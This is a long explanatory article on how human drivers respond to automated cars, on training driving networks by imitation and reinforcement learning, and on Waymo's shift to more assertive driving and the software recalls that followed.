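| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
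| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The difference in median gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 5.76 × 10⁻⁸), but the two sets of gaps overlap heavily. If one cut-in of each kind were picked at random, the gap in front of the Waymo car would be shorter about 57 percent of the time. Cut-ins in front of the Waymo car also happened at higher speeds. The comparison at similar speeds accounts for this and reduces the difference to 1.74 meters, which a car at 50 km/h covers in an eighth of a second.

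Shorter gaps are not necessarily more dangerous. Gaps under 5 meters were less common in front of the Waymo car. In 91.4 percent of cut-ins in front of it, the car cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap was steady or growing. Alhuraish and colleagues describe the speed difference as a higher closing speed, but by their definition a positive number means the car in front is pulling away.

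A driver who cuts in and then brakes can still create a hazard. In an example that the paper calls representative, the gap shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 meters during the maneuver, and the time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds. But the example was unusual in one respect, because the Waymo car was already closing on the other car when that car entered the lane. This was true of fewer than one in ten of these cut-ins.

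The paper also reports the smallest distance between the two cars during each lane change, with medians of 12.10 meters for the Waymo car and 13.21 for human drivers. Both are larger than the median gaps at entry, which is impossible if the lane change includes the moment of entry and both distances are measured from bumper to bumper. The differences are 4.5 and 3.6 meters, roughly the length of a car, so one of the distances may be measured between the cars' centers. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the exact gaps remain uncertain.

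### Exploitation or a fair judgment

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Some drivers may deliberately exploit the car because they know it won't speed up to close the gap or use its horn. Others may have learned, perhaps without thinking about it, that the car brakes smoothly and reliably, and so accept a shorter gap because they correctly judge the risk to be smaller.

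The recordings can't separate these explanations from each other, or from more ordinary ones. For example, a driver who is pulling away needs less room, whoever is behind. The Waymo car also keeps a larger distance from the car ahead than most drivers do, which changes the gaps available to other drivers. The study includes only the gaps that drivers took, so it can't show whether they would have turned down the same gap in front of a human driver. Some may not have noticed that the car was automated.

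Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, removed several of these alternatives by disguising a human-driven car as self-driving. The same professional drove a Toyota Prius at the same speeds in every run. In some runs, the car had a fake roof sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel. Eighteen men repeatedly encountered the Prius while driving their own cars on a quiet Dutch road.

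Participants lowered a hand at the last moment when they would still have pulled out in front of a Prius approaching at 40 km/h. They accepted significantly shorter gaps when the car looked automated (p = 0.001). About half of them then read a note saying that the car avoided risks and predicted other road users accurately, and their average shortest acceptable gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. The others read that the car could miss changes around it. Their gaps changed little, perhaps because they could see a person at the wheel.

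The participants also overtook the Prius. Those who had read the favorable note moved back in with a headway of 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.7 in runs without a note. But when they followed the Prius, they kept the same distance whether or not it looked automated. Soni and colleagues point out that participants came closer only when the Prius was behind them and they could expect it to keep a safe distance.

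This is better evidence that beliefs about the car matter than the Waymo recordings are, because the car drove the same way under both disguises. The result is consistent with either deliberate exploitation or honest trust in the car's braking. The sample was small, all male and mostly from technical professions, and the researchers had told participants how to recognize the automated car. Participants also faced none of the risk of pulling out late, because they only had to lower a hand.

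There is less evidence about pedestrians. Soni and colleagues found no consensus in earlier research on whether pedestrians and cyclists behave differently when they can tell that a car is automated. In one experiment they cite, which used video animations, cyclists who had read negative information about automated cars yielded to them more often. This suggests that trust affects cyclists too, but it does not show that pedestrians will dominate the streets.

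### Following an automated car

Results are less consistent for drivers who follow an automated car. *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues, 2019) used a line of three cars in which the middle one was either human-driven or an automated Chevy Bolt. Drivers of the last car behaved differently and felt more comfortable when following the automated Bolt. Soni and colleagues summarize the result as shorter headways and smoother driving, in a sample of nine people.

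Trust may explain part of the disagreement. *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (2020) reports an experiment with ten drivers. According to Soni and colleagues, those who believed in automated cars followed an automated car more closely, skeptics kept farther back, and neutral drivers did not change their distance. An average over all ten could therefore hide changes in both directions.

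Studies of how people follow automated cars disagree even when they use the same Waymo data. *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wen's team found shorter headways, steadier speeds and longer times to collision behind the Waymo car than behind human drivers, while Hu's team found almost no difference except closer following in congestion. Li's team attributes the disagreement to small samples and has published a much larger dataset from Lyft's automated cars, with over 29,000 recordings of people following an automated car and over 42,000 of people following a human driver.

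Wen, Jian and He used inverse reinforcement learning to test whether drivers' preferences change when they follow an automated car. They fitted rewards to 201 recordings of people following a Waymo car, and these rewards differed from those for people following human drivers. But the actual headways were nearly the same, averaging 2.46 seconds behind the Waymo car and 2.48 seconds behind human drivers across the paper's two main groups of drivers.

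The different rewards may partly reflect how the car in front drives. Lu, Tan and Zhang, in *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, attributed the smoother driving behind Waymo's cars mainly to those cars' steadier speed, and found no change in safety. A driver behind a car that seldom brakes has little reason to brake, so the rewards inferred by inverse reinforcement learning could reflect an easy situation rather than a preference. To separate the two influences, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, had people in a simulator follow cars whose appearance and driving style varied independently.

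### Cars that yield, never yield or respond

In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to automated cars with different driving styles. Fifty New York drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and used a steering wheel and pedals to cross an intersection with yield signs. The automated car adjusted its speed to arrive when they did. One version always yielded, another never did, and a third responded to the participant using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.

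The paper's trial counts show how often the participant crossed first:

| Automated car | Car had right of way | Participant had right of way | Right of way unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Responds to the participant | 45% | 69% | 60% |
| Never yields | 4% | 5% | 6% |

Right of way made little difference with the car that always yielded, and people usually went first even when it was the car's turn. This fits Millard-Ball's argument, though much of the effect comes from the car's own behavior, since someone has to go first. In about a quarter of encounters with this car, people still held back long enough for it to cross before them.

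Broaddus and colleagues then fitted a response map, a formula that predicts how hard a driver accelerates or brakes:

u(t) = w_h·x_h + w_av·x_av + b

Here x_h and x_av are the positions of the human's car and the automated car over a three-second window that ends half a second before t, to allow for reaction time. Linear regression gives the weights w_h and w_av and the constant b. The output runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration. Unlike a Stackelberg or Nash model, the formula does not assume that the driver chooses the best response.

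The researchers fitted a separate map for each combination of scenario, car type and who crossed first, wherever they had enough data. In one scenario where the automated car went first, the maps predicted that drivers would brake near the yielding and responsive cars but accelerate near the car that never yielded, because that car cleared the intersection quickly. In the scenario with unclear right of way, drivers facing the yielding car started forward early, then braked and waited.

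The maps' accuracy is harder to judge. All 31 maps had a mean squared error below 1, out of a possible 4, when predicting a trial left out of the fitting. But always predicting zero would also give an error of at most 1, because the true value stays between −1 and 1. The maps also describe reactions within an encounter, not what people learn over months of meeting the same kind of car. Sagheb and colleagues studied repeated encounters, which are better evidence of learning.

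### Response models that go out of date

A response model fitted to traffic among human drivers can mispredict traffic around an automated car. About 52% of cut-ins in front of human drivers left a gap of less than 10 meters, including 14% that left less than 5. For cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, the figures were 68% and 9%. A model fitted to the human data would therefore underestimate the share of cut-ins that leave 5 to 10 meters and overestimate the share that leave less than 5.

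Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars allow at least two extra meters when someone might cut in. The extra space would give the car more time to react, but it may also encourage more drivers to cut in. They also ask whether cars should vary their behavior slightly to make exploitation harder. However, drivers who adjust sensibly to reliable braking would then lose the information they depend on.

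In *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles* (2023), participants followed more closely and set off faster at traffic lights as the share of automated cars around them rose. A traffic simulator that is fitted to today's traffic, and whose simulated people treat every car alike, would not reproduce this change, so its estimates of capacity and safety could be wrong for a road with many automated cars.

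Data on how people treat one version of an automated car can also mislead engineers about how they will treat the next. If a company makes its cars more assertive, as Waymo has done, people may stop expecting the cars to yield and may start leaving larger gaps. The change could be most dangerous at first, while drivers still cut in expecting the car to make room. People may also carry expectations from one company's cars to another's, so a new company's cautious cars could encounter drivers who have learned to expect automated cars not to yield.

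Engineers can reduce these errors by recording how people respond to their own cars and refitting the model after each major change in driving style. Until enough new data arrive, the planner should give its old predictions less weight.

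## Training on fleets of human drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a list of features, and leaving one out distorts the weights on the others. A company with a fleet of cars can instead train a network on everything the cars recorded, and the network learns which details of a scene affect the driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used about 447,000 hours of driving by the human safety drivers in Waymo's cars. By contrast, Huang, Wu and Lv fitted each personal reward to about a minute of highway traffic.

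The style of a network trained this way depends mostly on the recordings and on any later training.

### Behavior cloning

Behavior cloning, the simplest way to use recordings, trains a network to predict what the human driver did next. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes an early large example from Waymo. The network takes in top-down images of an 80-by-80-meter area. These show the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits and planned route, the other road users as boxes, and the car's own path over the previous eight seconds. The network outputs a trajectory of ten points, 0.2 seconds apart, each with a position, heading and speed. Separate software turns this trajectory into steering and braking.

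Training minimizes a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the human's driving. For each point, the network assigns probabilities to the squares of a grid, and the main part of the loss is

loss = −log P(square the human driver reached)

The loss is 0.69 if the network gave that square a probability of 50 percent, and 2.30 if it gave 10 percent. Other terms in the loss penalize errors in heading, speed and the space the car would occupy. The training set contained about 26 million examples, equal to some 60 days of continuous driving.

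### How small errors compound

Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and, in situations like those in the recordings, gets one in 1,000 wrong. If it always recovered at once, it would make an average of 0.1 wrong decisions in ten seconds and 0.2 in twenty. But a wrong decision can take the car slightly off course, to a position the recordings don't cover. In the worst case, every later decision is also wrong, and the average rises to 4.9 in ten seconds and 18.8 in twenty, so doubling the time nearly quadruples the errors.

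*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes this compounding of errors and proposes an algorithm called DAgger. The model drives, an expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the answers become new training examples. This is hard to do with a real car because it requires letting a partly trained model make mistakes in traffic.

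Bansal and colleagues created the mistakes artificially. They took recorded trajectories, moved the middle point by up to half a meter in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original end point. From these examples, the network learns how to return the car to its lane. Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road, so the researchers added penalties for both.

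The researchers tested the result in simulation, starting the car off-center on the approach to a curve. With pure cloning, the car recovered in none of 20 trials, and with the altered examples added, it recovered in half. It recovered in all 20 once the researchers also added the penalties and made imitation count for less. In one version, they did this by ignoring the imitation loss for a random half of the examples. That version hit a parked car in 10 percent of trials, while the others hit it in about half. However, it also grazed the edge of the road in two trials while trying to pass a slow car.

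Pure cloning matched recorded driving more closely than the version that drove far better. A network can score well against recordings because every prediction starts from a position that a human driver reached. In closed-loop tests, the network has to continue from wherever its own earlier decisions have put the car.

### Learning the wrong cue

A cloned network can also predict the recordings well for the wrong reason. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds and the car records this ten times a second. A network that repeats the previous action gets 29 of the 30 braking frames right and misses only the first. When that network drives, there is no human braking for it to copy, so it never starts to brake.

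Bansal and colleagues warn that a network given the car's past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. They hid the past motion in half of the training examples to make the network rely on other cues. In 20 simulated scenes, the car then responded correctly whether or not the stop sign was present.

In another example, from *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a network sees the car's brake indicator light and learns to brake whenever the light is on. The hazard on the road caused both the braking and the light, but the light is the easier cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that more information can therefore make a cloned model perform worse. Their remedy is to let the model act, or to question an expert, until it is clear which cues cause the expert's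 actions.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) identifies a related failure, the inertia problem. A stationary car in the recordings is usually still stationary a moment later, so a car trained on them may not start moving again after it stops. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because they contain the same pattern.

### Averages that nobody drives

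Suppose half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle 2 meters to the left of its center and half pass 2 meters to the right. If the loss is the squared distance from the human's path, predicting either side gives an average loss of 8, because the prediction is 4 meters off half the time. Predicting the middle gives a loss of 4, so the network learns to drive into the obstacle.

The averaging of driving styles described earlier has the same cause, though it is less dangerous.

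A network can avoid averaging by giving probabilities to several trajectories. The network that Baniodeh and colleagues trained builds each trajectory from short movements, as MotionLM does, so repeated sampling produces different trajectories. Diffusion starts from random numbers and removes the noise in stages until a plausible trajectory remains. In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give their network a fixed list of 8,192 trajectories extracted from human driving and have it assign a probability to each.

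The car still has to choose one. In closed-loop tests, Baniodeh and colleagues sampled 128 plans and selected the one with the lowest value of

average distance to the other plans − α × (progress − average progress)

The first term favors typical plans, and α (alpha) sets the weight given to progress. Suppose 72 plans wait behind a cyclist and 56 pass, the two kinds are 10 meters apart on average, and passing covers 20 meters more. The average distance to all the plans is 4.4 meters for a waiting plan and 5.6 for a passing one, so the car waits unless α exceeds about 0.06. A hand-tuned weight can therefore make the car more or less assertive, even when its network was trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

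### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Recordings contain few crashes, so cloning teaches a car to avoid them only indirectly. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a Waymo study, added reinforcement learning. Their training objective is

total reward + λ × log-probability of the human's actions

where λ (lambda) sets the importance of imitation. The reward has only two parts. One is a penalty for coming within a meter of another vehicle, and the other is a similar penalty near or beyond the edge of the road. Imitation has to supply everything else, such as reasonable speeds and smooth steering.

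The researchers used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. A separate model scored each segment by how likely Waymo's existing planner was to crash or nearly crash there. The table shows results after training on the hardest 10 percent of segments. A failure is a collision or leaving the road. In closed-loop imitation, the network is trained in a simulator and rewarded for driving that resembles the recordings.

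| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination had 38 percent fewer failures than closed-loop imitation. Across all scenes it did no better, and it covered less distance. Some of its safety may therefore have come from driving shorter distances, although a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety.

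The simulator probably counted some failures unfairly. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could not react, so a car that slowed down more than the human had could be hit from behind. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method. Fifteen of the combined method's failures, and six of closed-loop imitation's, were collisions in which another vehicle hit the car because the car had departed from the recording. But the reward did not cover traffic rules, and seven of the combined method's failures involved entering the wrong lane or merging badly, compared with none for closed-loop imitation.

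### Fine-tuning on rules, ratings and takeovers

A distance-based loss gives the same penalty to a car that stops a meter short of the human's position and one that stops a meter beyond it, even if the second hits the car ahead. Shang and colleagues correct for this with a simulator that scores trajectories by rules. Collisions and leaving the drivable area can reduce the score to zero. Otherwise, progress and time to collision each make up five-twelfths of the score, and comfort makes up two-twelfths.

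They first train the network on a mixture of this score and similarity to the human's path, then fine-tune it on pairs of trajectories with direct preference optimization (DPO). The loss is

−log σ(β × [log(P(good)/P₀(good)) − log(P(bad)/P₀(bad))])

Here P is the network's current probability for a trajectory, P₀ is its probability before fine-tuning, β is a constant and σ is the choice formula from preference learning. The loss falls as the good trajectory becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. The bad trajectory is the one closest to the human's among those with a low safety score, so the network learns to reject driving that looks human but is dangerous.

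| Training signal | Overall score | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82.5 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 |
| Rules only | 87.2 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 |
| Both | 88.8 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| Both, then DPO | 90.0 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 |

Training on rules alone produced the most progress but the worst time-to-collision score, and adding imitation corrected this. The recorded human drivers scored 94.8 overall. Some of the improvement was expected because the test used the same score as the training. The preferences came entirely from rules, not human raters. Nearly every method in the study, including imitation alone, scored at least 99.8 out of 100 for comfort, so this kind of training can teach a car little about which rides people find comfortable.

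Human raters can judge scenes that are hard to cover with rules, such as a flock of birds on the road. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released *WOD-E2E*, a dataset with about 12 hours of rare situations from Waymo's cars. For part of the dataset, trained raters scored three possible trajectories per scene. Each trajectory started with 10 points, and raters took off 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency.

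A model's plan gets the same score as a rated trajectory if it stays close enough to that trajectory. Beyond that margin, the score falls quickly, to a minimum of 4. At 40 km/h or more, a plan can be 1.8 meters to the side or 7.2 meters ahead or behind after five seconds and still get the full score. This margin is reasonable for judging whether a car handled an emergency, but at 40 km/h, 7.2 meters is about 0.65 seconds of headway, a difference many passengers would notice.

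Xu and colleagues found only a mild relation between this rater score and distance from the recorded path across 19 entries in a public competition. Poutine, which used the rater score as its reinforcement learning reward, scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded path, scored 7.56. The comparison supports training on ratings, but the two models also used different data, and Poutine was trained on the same score that the competition measured.

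The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has used fine-tuning to change driving style. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue that even models with several outputs favor the most common behavior. Labeling scenes by hand proved too slow, so they found situations where styles differ by using records of drivers taking over from the car, sorted into six classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative." This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, such as overtaking a cyclist instead of following.

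Their diffusion model generates eight trajectories for a scene, and each gets a reward based on how close it is to the aggressive driver's recorded path. People select the example recordings but don't score the trajectories themselves. Training makes trajectories with above-average rewards more likely, while a small cloning term preserves the model's earlier abilities.

Five annotators compared the fine-tuned models with the original. They judged that the model trained by reinforcement learning matched the aggressive style at least as well as the original in 75 percent of cases, and that the model fine-tuned by ordinary imitation did so in 65 percent. Both figures include ties, and the researchers had picked 199 clips where the original model clearly departed from the intended style. The result shows that fine-tuning can shift a large model's style, but the percentages probably overstate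 how often people would notice.

Reinforcement learning also made the model's trajectories less varied. On ordinary driving, their average error fell from 1.04 to 0.91 meters, but the error of the trajectory closest to the human's rose from 0.37 to 0.58 meters. The model had become less likely to include the maneuver that the human chose.

### Scaling with data and compute

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. The prediction loss fell steadily as they used more computation, C, following

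loss = a × C^b + constant

with a negative b. For a given amount of computation, the best number of parameters grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of examples to C^0.44. With ten times the computation, a company should therefore make the network about 4.3 times as large and use about 2.8 times as many examples.

The best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same amount of computation. The smaller size helps in a car, which has to run the network several times a second, but it also means that data can run out sooner. The constant may represent the part of human driving that nobody can predict, but the researchers suspect that overlapping examples, a limited dataset and missing details of the scene also contribute to it.

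Larger networks also drove better in closed-loop simulation, although earlier studies had often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving. Those studies compared different designs, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale and tuned α so that every network was about equally assertive. The failures they counted included causing a collision and making much more or much less progress than the human driver, so part of the improvement is closer imitation, which may not be safer or more pleasant.

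Other studies have had similar results with less data. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that larger networks did better on Waymo's public dataset when they had enough examples. When Li and colleagues increased their training data more than sevenfold, from 810,000 to 6 million samples, the error of the closest trajectory fell by only 8 percent.

A small network can also match a larger one by generating more trajectories per decision, up to 1,024 in the Waymo study. Beyond a certain number of trajectories, a larger network performs better with the same amount of computation.

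### Choosing what to learn from

Most driving is uneventful, so a random sample contains millions of nearly identical examples. Lu and colleagues found that training a network to imitate human driving in only the hardest 10 percent of scenes, instead of all of them, reduced its failure rate across all scenes from 4.35 to 3.64 percent. Training on only the hardest 1 percent raised the failure rate to 6.85 percent. The network needs difficult examples and enough ordinary driving to learn what is normal. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites similar evidence that adding rare scenarios helps more than adding random ones.

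Finding those scenarios takes both software and people. Xu and colleagues used rules and a vision-language model to select 6,888 miles from 6.4 million miles of Waymo driving. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of that selection, or 0.03 percent of the original distance. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes a similar process in which software scores each clip for difficulty and experts check those that score at least 5 out of 10. The experts accepted 82 percent of the clips they checked. Roadwork makes up a large share of the resulting set, so a company that trains on such a set may have to rebalance it.

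Selecting rare scenes does not remove bad driving from the training data. To control quality, Baniodeh and colleagues used only recordings of safety drivers. A carmaker that records its customers also collects speeding, tailgating and distraction, and a model that clones their driving reproduces these faults. Excluding every clip with hard braking would remove some careless drivers, but also drivers who braked correctly for a child running into the road. Someone has to judge whether the driver caused the emergency or responded to it.

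The same problem arises when a network learns from the traffic around the fleet. Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks without the Waymo car's own trajectories and found that ten miles of observing other road users were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations. Observing traffic is a cheap way to collect data from new places, but the company knows nothing about those drivers. The observed vehicles were all near a Waymo car, so recordings from elsewhere might be less useful.

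### How companies' approaches differ

Papers from Waymo, Nvidia and Li Auto show three ways to combine these steps. They describe research models, which may differ from the software in the companies' commercial cars.

| Company and model | Main input | First training | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, scaling study | Map, traffic lights and positions of road users | Predicting recorded movements of eight road users | Brief fine-tuning to follow a route |
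| Nvidia, Alpamayo-R1 | Video from several cameras and the car's recent motion | General questions about images and video, then trajectories | Written explanations of driving decisions, then reinforcement learning |
| Li Auto, TrajHF | Front cameras, laser sensor and recent motion | Imitating ordinary driving | Reinforcement learning toward an aggressive style |

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) starts from a vision-language model with general knowledge of the physical world. It generates a short explanation of what the car should do and why, then a trajectory of about six seconds. Reinforcement learning rewards good explanations, as judged by another AI model, and agreement between the explanation and the trajectory. The paper also warns that the explanations themselves can contain wrong cues, because labelers who watch the whole clip may justify a decision by something that happened after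 it.

In difficult cases, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 percent more accurately than a version that output only trajectories. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. Performance improved as the model grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The largest version is about 60 times the size of Waymo's largest network in the scaling study, but the two are hard to compare because Waymo's network receives the positions of other road users and Nvidia's has to detect them in images. On the road, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, and Nvidia reports that it drove successfully in a city.

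In 2023, the British company Wayve scaled up a different kind of model that generates video of how a drive might continue. Baniodeh and colleagues note that Wayve used 4,700 hours of driving, about a hundredth of their own dataset, and that the video improved with larger models and more computation.

Waymo's researchers adjusted assertiveness after training by changing one number, α, while Li Auto's trained an aggressive style into the network. Changing α affects only how much the car favors progress when choosing among plans it has already generated. Li Auto's method can teach new maneuvers, such as using the oncoming lane to pass a cyclist, but each style needs its own recordings and training. Alpamayo-R1 can take a written command as input, though its main results concern accuracy and safety rather than style.

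## Whether human-like driving is the right target

A network trained on a fleet's recordings begins by imitating people, and its developers must decide how much of that imitation to keep. People who call for human-like driving can mean three things. Human-like motion means the car's speeds, gaps and steering resemble a person's. Human-like predictability means others on the road can anticipate the car as well as they can a human driver. Human-level safety means the car crashes no more often than people do.

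A car can meet one of these goals without meeting the others. A car that rolls slowly through a stop sign drives as many people do, but it may hit a cyclist it failed to detect. A tram doesn't move like a car, yet drivers can easily predict where it will go.

### The case for driving like a person

Schwarting and colleagues define socially compliant driving as behaving predictably toward others, and argue that this requires a car to be as human-like as possible. Drivers learn to interpret traffic by driving among other people. When an oncoming driver slows down, for example, someone waiting to turn left usually takes it as an invitation to go first. A car that neither gives nor understands such signals leaves other drivers unsure what it will do and holds up traffic, especially at intersections.

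The researchers cite an analysis of crashes involving automated cars in California. In 57 percent of them, a human driver hit the automated car from behind, often because it had done something unexpected. However, this high share doesn't prove that automated cars are hit from behind more often than human drivers are. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them. An automated car that avoids 50 of the other 70 crashes but none of these 30 would be hit from behind in 60 percent of its crashes, even though it is hit from behind just as often over the same distance.

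Automated cars also may not need to drive like humans to be predictable. In the Dutch experiment with a disguised Prius, drivers accepted shorter gaps when they thought the car was automated, so people can form separate expectations of automated cars. People could learn to predict a car with a consistent style of its own, though this would take time and they might have to learn again for each company's cars.

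### Following the drivers nearby

Human drivers also know things that an automated car doesn't. In *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (Landolfi and Dragan, 2018), a simulated car copies the drivers around it when they all behave alike. If every car ahead swerves at the same spot, there is probably something to avoid, even if the car's sensors show an empty lane. The planner maximizes

R = own reward − β × Σ d(μ, ψ) / σ²

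Here ψ (psi) is a feature of the car's planned movement, such as its speed or direction, and μ (mu) is the average of that feature in a group of other cars. The function d measures the distance between the two, σ² is the variance within the group, and β sets the weight on matching the group. The sum covers several features and three groups: cars that have passed through the car's current position, cars in its lane, and all cars nearby. Because the distance is divided by the variance, the car follows a group less closely the more the cars in it differ.

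Suppose the speed limit is 65 mph and the car's own reward subtracts the square of the difference between its speed and the limit. Three nearby cars are driving at 69, 70 and 71 mph, with an average of 70 and a variance of 1. With β at 1 and d as the squared difference, the car settles at 67.5 mph, halfway between the limit and the others' average. If the three are instead driving at 55, 70 and 85 mph, the average is still 70 but the variance is 225, and the car stays at almost exactly 65 mph.

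Landolfi and Dragan tried the method in four scenes. The cohesive car swerved around a stalled car it could not see, while an ordinary planner crashed into it. It moved right for an ambulance without a rule about ambulances. It sped up when everyone else was speeding. In the fourth scene, three cars ahead took an exit and the cohesive car followed them off the highway, although its route went straight.

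The researchers then showed people videos of both cars in all four scenes, and most preferred the cohesive one. Since people may have preferred it only because it didn't crash, the researchers ran a second study without the stalled car. In that study, 83 percent would rather ride in the cohesive car and 91 percent would rather share the road with it, even though it took the wrong exit. The reported statistics imply only about 12 participants, so these percentages represent ten and eleven people. The cohesive car also had the advantage in two of the three remaining scenes, and the result might have been different if more scenes had involved wrong exits.

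The method treats agreement among drivers as evidence, but drivers also copy one another. When three cars swerve in a row, the second and third may be copying the first driver's mistake. Landolfi and Dragan describe social cohesion as a temporary aid because there should be fewer human drivers to follow over time, though they suggest that automated cars might also follow one another. If most of the surrounding cars did so, a single error could spread from car to car.

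### The case against copying people

People speed, drive when tired and look at their phones, so a reward that models them well may be a bad goal for a car, as Sun and colleagues warned. The speeding scene shows that a car can learn to commit a violation even from drivers it has just encountered.

Training only on selected drivers, as Waymo did with its safety drivers, removes part of the problem, but not the limits that all people share, such as reaction time.

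The same maneuver can also carry a different risk when an automated car performs it instead of a person. People's driving habits depend on human eyesight and understanding of a scene, while an automated car may see better in every direction but fail to recognize a police officer's gesture. For *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) interviewed a San Francisco resident who makes rolling stops when she considers it safe. She didn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stopped completely on an empty street, but she didn't entirely trust it to judge the risk of a rolling stop.

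### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's robotaxis used to be extremely polite, always letting the other driver go first at a four-way stop, as Bindley recalled in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). That had changed by late 2025. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive." He said this was necessary to operate at scale in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

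Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane on a street with a double yellow line. Drivers should not cross the line, but they should not obstruct traffic either. A person would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same. One frequent rider said the cars had become useful downtown, where a Waymo had once left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car.

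Other people described behavior that is harder to defend. One driver saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel. A pedestrian said a car began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. Another car changed lanes without signaling. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but state law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver. Another report described a rolling stop, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Waymo confirmed it had changed its cars' driving style but said it had not set out to break rules. These accounts can't show how often violations happen, and a growing fleet produces more sightings even if each car drives as before.

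Several recalls followed, all for breaking rules or entering closed roads:

- In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the company installed it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.
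- In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as reported in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) places these incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix.
- In November 2026, it issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for not staying stopped when police directed traffic by hand, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

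The last two recalls came days after California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety." The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth had tried to pass a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The company said no collisions or injuries were connected with the closed-lane problem.

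None of these reports attributes the incidents to the assertive style. Driving into a construction zone looks like a failure to recognize a closure, which a car programmed to drive cautiously could make too. The assertive style seems more likely to have played a part in the highway patrol incident. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that officers had stopped traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris, and that the car edged toward an opening beside them until they closed it. Waymo wants its cars to go around stopped delivery trucks, but a car that does this also has to recognize exceptions, such as a school bus or a police roadblock, which a person recognizes without much thought.

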